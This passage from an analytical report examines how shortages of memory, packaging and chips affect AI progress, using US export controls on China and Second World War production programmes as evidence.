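Even the 15 percent in the example depends on what counts as cost. Epoch AI puts the B200's memory at $2,900, which is 45 percent of its manufacturing cost but only about 9 percent of the implied price. Across all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, memory rose from 52 percent of component cost in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent over the same period, although it was one of the main limits on production, probably because TSMC rationed its capacity among customers instead of raising prices as far as it could. If so, packaging's share of cost understates the value of one more unit, and Hulten's theorem would give the wrong answer even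 for a small change.

### How buyers adapt

Buyers look for ways around a shortage, whether the cause is a full factory, an export ban or a bombing raid. The clearest example in memory is Nvidia, which was reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip in October 2026. According to IT之家, this would give each GPU a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 percent more GPUs. Each unit of memory would cost 10 to 20 percent more. Each GPU could also handle fewer long requests at once, so useful work would rise by less than 50 percent. But Nvidia could respond to a 20 percent cut in memory supply without making 20 percent fewer chips.

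Packaging customers are turning to suppliers other than TSMC. 聯合新聞網 reports a forecast that the packaging companies ASE and Amkor will do similar packaging on 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026 and about a fifth of what TSMC's customers will need. Much of this is for server processors, whose makers could not get enough of TSMC's capacity. Amazon plans to use Intel's technology to package some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028. TSMC would still package 86 percent of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027.

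AI companies can also outbid other buyers. AI chips use only a small part of advanced logic production, so their designers could take more of the capacity now used for phones and computers. AI chips already use most HBM, but memory makers can produce more of it with wafers that would have gone to ordinary DRAM. This leaves less DRAM for phones and other products. CNews reports that memory for phones and laptops had become noticeably more expensive, and that Samsung expected worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent in 2026.

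High prices also pay for new factories, but these arrive late. TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are each to invest 400 trillion won (about $266 billion) under a South Korean plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years. Micron raised its planned US investment through 2035 from $200 billion to more than $250 billion.

These adjustments help explain why the computing power of AI chips sold kept growing about 2.5-fold a year despite the shortages. TSMC's packaging capacity grew only about 1.9-fold a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, so the computing power per packaged wafer must have grown about 1.3-fold a year. Sales might have grown faster with unlimited memory and packaging, but nobody can observe how much faster.

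### From fewer chips to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect what AI agents can do. It uses a measure from the research organisation METR called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

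Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. In the long run, if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the relation is:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute

The first number means 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 percent. The 0.95 also includes the improvement in algorithms that comes from 1 percent more experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

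Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, agents reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

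That slowdown comes from a financial plan, but the same relation can be applied to a shortage of parts. If compute growth fell from 4.2-fold a year (Epoch's rate for the largest training runs) to 2.5-fold (the rate for chips sold), a seven-month doubling time would become about 11 months. By contrast, a single 20 percent loss of compute would set progress back by only about two months if growth then continued at 4.2-fold. A shortage therefore delays progress mostly by lowering the growth rate year after year.

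Assuming that algorithms depend only on compute is close to assuming that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, which the evidence leaves open. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in their model, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. That version still leaves out AI systems that do research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the trend, METR expects compute limits to slow progress only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in algorithms. METR also expects AI to take over much of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

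Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays get longer, rising from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

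The steady trend behind the forecast may also have ended. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Faster growth would bring every milestone forward, so the forecast's dates deserve little weight. Its prediction that slower compute growth would delay progress is much more plausible than its estimate of how long the delay would be.

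### What suppliers' profits reveal

Suppliers have made far more money from the AI boom than developers have. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Samsung kept just over half, even though it also makes phones and appliances. Nvidia's latest gross margin, which does not subtract research or administrative costs, was 74.8 percent. In 2025, TSMC's gross margin was about 60 percent and ASML's about 53 percent. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in.

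These margins are a poor guide to how much each company contributes. ASML is the only company that can make EUV machines, yet it has the lowest margin of these suppliers. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*, although customers were already buying all the HBM it could produce. Three years later it made a profit of 83 trillion won. AI chips needed its memory in both years, but in 2023 the company was also selling ordinary memory in a weak market.

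Suppose a manufacturer has packaging for 100 chips but memory for only 90. It will pay almost the whole value of a chip for one more set of memory, because that lets it sell another chip, while extra packaging is worthless to it. If the supply of memory rises to 110 sets, packaging becomes the limit and the positions reverse. The manufacturer can now sell 100 chips instead of 90, and each chip still needs both parts, but nearly all the scarcity profit has moved from the memory supplier to the packaging supplier.

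A high margin can therefore help an investor choose what kind of factory to build, because it can show where an extra unit would help most. It can also come from market power. If the three big memory makers are holding back supply, as Han's account suggests, part of their profit comes from a shortage they are helping to create. Long construction times and deliberate restraint would both produce high prices, so margins alone cannot distinguish between them.

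Developers' losses are no better as a measure. A developer can lose money because it is paying now for models it will sell later, or because competition forces it to pass most of the benefit of better methods on to customers. If power limits slow data centre construction in 2028, memory makers could also lose much of their profit, even though each chip would still need as much memory.

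## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. Chinese developers therefore offer a test of what capable teams can do with less access to those chips, though a poor one, because the rules kept changing and many chips reached China anyway. By most recent measures, their best models are four to eight months behind the American frontier. If developers in both countries used equally good methods, a four- to ninefold shortage of compute would cause a lag of about seven months, so the gap can be explained without assuming that Chinese developers are unusually skilled.

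### What the rules banned and what reached China

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rules banned exports of chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which does AI arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. The department extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, which went on sale in China in 2024. From April 2025 the H20 needed an export licence. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

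The rules made computing expensive in China without cutting it off. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, with the combined computing power of 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100 equivalent. In the largest alleged smuggling case, servers worth $2.5 billion at the manufacturer's price had the power of about 141,000 H100s, or about $18,000 per H100 equivalent. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, but even then these would have cost less than half as much as the H20s for the same computing power. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because the chip has plenty of fast memory and runs finished models better than its arithmetic speed suggests.

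The US formally loosened its controls again in 2026. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was starting production of the H200, an H100 with more memory, for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). But at the end of April, Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal shipments uncertain.

### What DeepSeek did with its chips

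DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and surprised many people with how well it performed for its cost. V3 is weak evidence about the effect of the 2023 ban, since DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally before the ban.

In its technical report, DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, but it was harder to achieve on H800s because V3's mixture-of-experts design creates a lot of traffic between chips, and the H800's chip-to-chip links are relatively slow.

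DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by limiting each token to sub-networks on at most four servers, assigning 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to moving data, and scheduling the work so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit. They also used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications. These measures kept the chips busy but could not make up for having fewer of them. The bigger saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about a twentieth of the model's parameters for each token and was also available to American developers.

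The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 is the number of chip-hours used in training multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes staff and the purchase of the chips. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 12 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending at two other Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its R&D computing for V3 cost roughly $25 million to $45 million.

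DeepSeek then improved its models quickly while using hardly any more training compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of compute and scores on its Capabilities Index, with two American models for comparison. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
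| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in the year from V3 to V3.2, with 27 percent more training compute. The best American score rose at a similar pace, gaining 16 points in 13 months, from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from reasoning techniques, which OpenAI had introduced first. The 27 percent figure excludes the extra compute these techniques need to answer questions and any growth in DeepSeek's experiments.

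The updated R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three to ten each year, three months of progress would explain a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8. DeepSeek's skill could explain the remaining factor of five or six, but Anthropic may also have spent compute on abilities that the index measures poorly, and DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of American models.

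China's own chips have been harder to use for training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems, while still using Huawei's to run the model. The reported problems included unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. These faults do more damage in training, when thousands of chips must work together for weeks, than when a model is answering separate requests.

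### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measures of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three. It was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which suggests an even longer lag, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about that much and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

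The choice of method matters because developers release models only every few months, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the follower with the frontier model scoring just above it, the one just below it or a smooth line through all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out seven and a half months earlier. It scored 3.5 points below GPT-5, which came out less than four months earlier, but the uncertainty in those two scores is larger than the difference, so either lag is defensible.

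To judge the export controls, we need to compare models by country rather than by whether their weights are open. OpenAI and Google release some open models, while Alibaba offers some of its best models only through its own service. The country behind the leading open models has also changed. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the open models that drew the most attention were almost always Meta's until about 2025, and now all come from China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

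Two government bodies have tested Chinese models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

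| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

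When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 attempts to exploit known software flaws, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. In a 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

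### How long a lag to expect from a tenfold shortage

A tenfold gap in compute between US and Chinese developers is a reasonable starting assumption. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba probably have much more compute than those two.

Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 19 months (log 10 / log 4.2 = 1.6 years), so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have as much as the leader had about 19 months ago. Chinese developers' observed lags are less than half as long, which looks like evidence that they have made up for most of the shortage.

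But the calculation leaves out improvements in methods. The follower can use today's methods, which the leader didn't have 19 months ago. If both have the same methods today, the follower has a tenth of the leader's *effective* compute. With methods improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year, rather than 4.2-fold.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold shortage |
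|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2-fold | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 12.6-fold | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 42-fold | 7 months |

At the faster rate, which was Anson Ho's best guess in his review for Epoch AI, a tenfold shortage alone produces the average Chinese lag. By the same formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.4-fold shortage at the slower rate and an 8.9-fold shortage at the faster one.

Assuming that Chinese developers have equally good methods tends to understate their expected lag. If new methods took four months to reach them, the expected lag would rise to between 10 and 13 months. Some of the most important methods also save less compute at smaller scale, which would lengthen the lag further. If the leaders' training compute has recently grown only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, a tenfold shortage would mean a lag of 9 to 14 months even with equal methods. Lags as short as four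 months therefore still need an explanation.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

One possible explanation is that Chinese developers have more chips than the controls allow. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and comparable to what xAI had at the time.

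Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One was to add up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then adjust for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The other was to multiply the likely number of sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates rely on some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

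Some of the known cases are very large. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that sent them on to China, although they stated explicitly in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No one has proven that the rest went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

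Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. That is a plausible share for one route out of a total of 660,000, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

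Even smuggling on this scale would shorten the lag only modestly. China had legally imported or domestically produced the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, so smuggling increased its total by about 55 percent. By the calculation above, that increase would shorten the lag by one and a half to two months, or by up to four months at the top of Epoch AI's range. The effect could be larger for a developer that obtained a big share of the smuggled chips.

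Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to bring the models home. Tom's Hardware reports that the engineers' company had previously rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, and that the Malaysian data centre asked it to register locally to avoid scrutiny. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some exceptions. Epoch AI left such chips out of its estimate, and nobody has published a reliable total.

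Stockpiles matter less as time passes. A developer that bought its chips in 2023 can keep using them, but if its compute stays the same, it falls behind the frontier by a further factor of 4.2 each year. The effect of a ban therefore builds up slowly, and a strong model in the first year or two is weak evidence of how large that effect will eventually be.

### Borrowing compute through distillation

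A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's stronger one, and so benefit from compute that it never paid for and that its own figures leave out. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer many of DeepSeek-R1's abilities to another model.

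DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation can work well, though it evidently transfers some skills to a small model much better than others. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, which scores 97.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5 percent on the GPQA science questions. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. The one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science, where guessing would earn 25 percent.

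In the Epoch AI analysis, Ho guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, the lag expected from a tenfold shortage falls from between 7 and 11 months to between 4 and 6, which is close to the shorter estimates. This calculation may count some savings twice, because estimates of how fast methods improve already include some distillation. To make a model good at reasoning, developers also need to let it learn from its own attempts, and they have to do that part of the training themselves.

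When a Chinese developer saves chips by distilling an American model, part of the credit belongs to the American company's researchers and chips. The export controls therefore do not really show what Chinese developers could achieve if the world had fewer chips, only what they can achieve with fewer of their own. Distillation also helps only with catching up, because a developer that relies on a rival's outputs has to wait until the rival releases a model.

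Some of the apparent closeness may come from developers tuning models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to improve public scores. On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have trained for, open models were about seven months behind. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was also longer than the four-month average. That average is therefore probably too short, perhaps by a few months. American companies also sometimes don't release their best models, which makes the true gap even larger.

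### Whether the controls show that chips are decisive

People who think chips are decisive can point out that no Chinese model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, even though China has many skilled researchers. Chinese developers also depend on methods that companies with more compute worked out first. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with reasoning models, the study of scaling laws, and modern language models based on the Transformer. If developers need a lot of compute to find such methods, comparing training runs understates the harm from a compute shortage.

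The lag alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. European developers could buy any chip they could afford and have not led the index either. American companies have more money, pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does and attract many of China's best graduates. The index comparison also starts after the first controls took effect, so it can't show how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them.

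The argument that skill can compensate for limited chips rests mainly on how much Chinese developers get from each operation. Part of the evidence is DeepSeek's progress on nearly constant compute. Another part is a comparison between open models that Alibaba and OpenAI released within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, each using just under 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 146 on the index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141, according to Epoch AI. The difference is within the margin of error, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best secret methods into a model it was giving away. Still, the comparison does not suggest that Chinese developers are less efficient.

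On balance, the evidence suggests that chips strongly affect who leads, while skill, copying and distillation let others follow closely. A chip shortage can be harmful even if the resulting lag is short. A tenfold shortage puts a developer only 7 to 11 months behind because effective compute has been growing so fast. If it grew just threefold a year, the lag would be about 25 months.

The most useful data for answering this question would be each developer's total compute, including rented chips and experiments, and results on private tests for models trained with equal compute. Changes in access to American models would also provide evidence. In June 2026 the US government required licences before Anthropic could supply its two most advanced models to any foreigner, and the company withdrew them worldwide, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. If such a restriction lasted, Chinese developers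 would fall further behind to the extent that they had relied on distillation.

The growth of American data centres may provide another test of whether skill can replace chips. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the compute gap between the United States and China has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the capability gap has too. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. If the compute shortage went from tenfold to thirtyfold, the calculation above would give a lag of 11 to 16 months. If Chinese developers instead stayed about seven months behind, on tests they had not seen and without access to the newest American models, that would be good evidence that skill can replace a large number of chips.

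## The atomic bomb and the Liberty ship

The same question about laboratories, factories and supplies applies to two American programmes of the Second World War, whose records are fuller than those AI companies publish. The Manhattan Project spent about 4 percent of its money at the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, but every bomb depended on that laboratory's work. Shipyards building Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, cut the labour needed for each one by more than half in three years. Economists first attributed this to growing experience, but later research attributed much of it to new equipment and to improvements that came with time.

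### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project made two materials whose atoms split easily enough to sustain the chain reaction in an atomic bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains only 0.7 percent of it. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, turned uranium into plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending up to the end of 1945, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

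| Site or purpose | Spending ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge also had a research laboratory, which cost $27 million. If we add it to Los Alamos and the separate research line, research comes to 9 percent of the total.

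The workforce was even more lopsided. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 129,000 people, about 84,500 of them building plants and 40,500 running them. Los Alamos had perhaps 2,000, less than 2 percent of the total.

Science and industry overlapped more than these numbers show. University physicists had worked out the processes the plants used, and industrial engineers sometimes corrected the physicists. At Hanford, the physicists thought a reactor needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium, but engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, insisted on room for 2,004. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it soon lost power because the reaction produced xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons. Filling the extra tubes with uranium solved the problem, and without them the project would probably have lost months.

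### A small laboratory that every bomb needed

Los Alamos originally planned to use the same simple design for uranium and plutonium bombs. A gun inside the bomb would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would be large enough for a chain reaction.

In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge. Earlier samples, from a particle accelerator, had been purer. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. Removing the plutonium-240 would have been harder than separating uranium, because the two kinds of plutonium atom differ even less in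 mass.

The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July 1944, when Hanford was only months from starting production. It reorganised around implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This is much faster than a gun, so stray neutrons have less time to start the chain reaction too early. The scientists had to make the explosive waves arrive almost simultaneously, which nobody had done before. They tested the design successfully in July 1945.

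Brookings lists four atomic devices: the test device, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and one that the United States did not use. Only the Hiroshima bomb contained Oak Ridge uranium.

| Site | Share of spending | Devices that needed its product or design |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 63% | 1 of 4 |
| Hanford | 21% | 3 of 4 |
| Los Alamos | 4% | 4 of 4 |

Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion for one bomb, while Hanford cost $130 million for each of three. One reason for the difference is that the project's leaders did not know which route to a bomb would work, so they paid for several. Oak Ridge's plants also went on making uranium for later weapons, so it would be unfair to charge their whole cost to the first bomb.

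The last column doesn't account for how the project would have adapted to each loss. Without the uranium plants, it could have spent that money on more reactors. Without Los Alamos, another group might have designed the uranium gun, which was simple enough that the army used it without a full test. Implosion would have been much harder to replace, and without it Hanford's plutonium would have been useless for a bomb.

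### Waiting for uranium

Supplies still determined much of the schedule. Los Alamos had the Hiroshima bomb ready, except for its uranium, at the beginning of May 1945, but did not have the last uranium parts until late July. The bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of what Oak Ridge had made by then. Better design work at that stage could not have produced a uranium gun bomb sooner. After the attack on Nagasaki, the project expected to have another plutonium bomb in about ten days and then three a month, a rate that depended heavily on Hanford's output.

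In 1944 the project added a plant called S-50, which used heat to raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium from 0.72 percent to about 0.86 percent. That was far too little for a bomb, but it gave the larger plants slightly richer material to start with. A magnetic separator given this uranium would collect about a fifth more uranium-235 in the same time. S-50 cost $16 million, less than 1 percent of the project's spending, and it raised the output of two larger plants that had cost almost $1 billion.

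The magnetic separators needed huge electrical coils, and copper was scarce because the armed forces needed it for ammunition and wiring. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had plenty in its vaults. From 1942 the Treasury lent the project about 13,000 tonnes, worth about $300 million, or four times what Los Alamos spent. The army returned almost all of it, the last in 1970.

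How replaceable an input is therefore depends on how broadly we define it. The separators needed a good conductor, but it did not have to be copper. An analyst who overlooked the Treasury's silver would have greatly overestimated the harm a copper shortage would do to the bomb programme. The country also gave up little by making the loan, because silver in a vault had few other wartime uses.

### What made Liberty ships cheaper to build

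American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, most of them to one basic design. The labour needed per ship fell 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, according to the economist Leonard Rapping's *Learning and World War II Production Functions* (1965). At Calship, a large yard in California, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and the quickest later ship took 406,000.

Building time is a poor measure of how productive the yards became, because it fell faster than labour per ship. The first ships took about 230 days and the average later fell to about 42, a drop of 82 percent, while labour per ship fell 55 percent. Workers must therefore have put about two and a half times as many hours a day into each ship under construction. Yards also built large sections elsewhere before laying the keel, which used labour but did not count towards the official building time.

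Rapping emphasised learning by individuals and organisations as they built more ships. This was plausible because the managers, though experienced, were new to shipbuilding, as were many of their workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) reported that shipbuilding employment grew from 63,000 in January 1935 to 1,722,000 in December 1943. It credited mass-production methods with reducing the labour per vessel.

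Earlier studies had poor data on how much equipment the yards added over time. In a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, the economist Peter Thompson (1997) filled this gap with historical records from Calship. He found that output per worker had risen along with equipment per worker, while quality had fallen. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. After accounting for equipment, quality and changes in production methods, he could attribute almost none of the rise in output per worker to learning.

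The published version, Thompson (2001), is less sweeping. It found that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to including the new data on equipment, and that yards had achieved part of the productivity increase by letting quality fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarise it as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from more capital.

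A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Cutting labour to 45 percent of its old level raises output per hour 2.2-fold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each worker's equipment tripled and that output per hour is proportional to equipment per worker to the power of 0.3. Equipment then raises output per hour 1.4-fold, and everything else raises it 1.6-fold. On a log scale, equipment accounts for 41 percent of the gain, which a study that ignored equipment would wrongly credit to learning.

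Even good data on equipment can't completely separate its effect from that of experience, because managers may learn from the first ships which cranes and welding machines to buy. Gains from experience would then be counted as gains from equipment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported high turnover in the shipyards, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the yards lost what they had learned much more slowly than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps not at all. If that knowledge had been mostly in workers' heads, the yards should have lost a lot of it as people left. The finding fits the idea that much of the knowledge was in the yards' methods and layout, though it doesn't prove it.

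Some of the apparent learning in war production may also have come from the military's choice of suppliers. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning By Necessity*, found that American aircraft plants that received large orders had often been improving beforehand, apparently because the military sent orders to plants that were already more productive. To account for this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy, which shifted demand between broad types of aircraft for reasons unrelated to any one plant.

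Measured this way, higher demand did raise productivity, but mainly at plants already near full capacity. They modernised their methods, worked to reduce absenteeism and turnover, and passed some production to smaller feeder plants. In Ilzetzki's view, they improved because they could not otherwise fill their orders, and they learned little just from making more aircraft. DeepSeek's work on its slow chip-to-chip links is a similar response to a tight limit, although its limit came from export controls rather than a surge in orders.

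*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, however, reports that American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient during the war. Output from a given combination of labour and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 11 percent in total. The paper argues that economists' interest in learning has obscured the costs of the sudden switch to war production. Liberty ships are famous partly because their production went so well, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when a government orders more of something.

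### Separating experience from the passing of time

Lafond and colleagues tried to separate the effects of experience and time for war production generally. They began with Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, which relates a product's cost to the total number made so far. They added a second term for improvements that arrive with time, whatever a factory produces:

unit cost = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

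Z is cumulative production, b is how strongly experience lowers cost, and a is the rate at which cost falls with time alone. If production grows at a steady rate g, then Z eventually grows at about the same rate, and cost falls at a rate of a + bg. The data show only that sum. Suppose cost falls by 5 percent a month while production grows by 10 percent a month. Experience could explain all of the fall in cost (b = 0.5, a = 0), time could explain all of it (b = 0, a = 0.05), or each could explain part of it (b = 0.2, a = 0.03).

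Cause and effect are also hard to separate in peacetime, because lower prices lead customers to buy more. Producers would then gain experience as costs fell, even if experience had no effect on costs.

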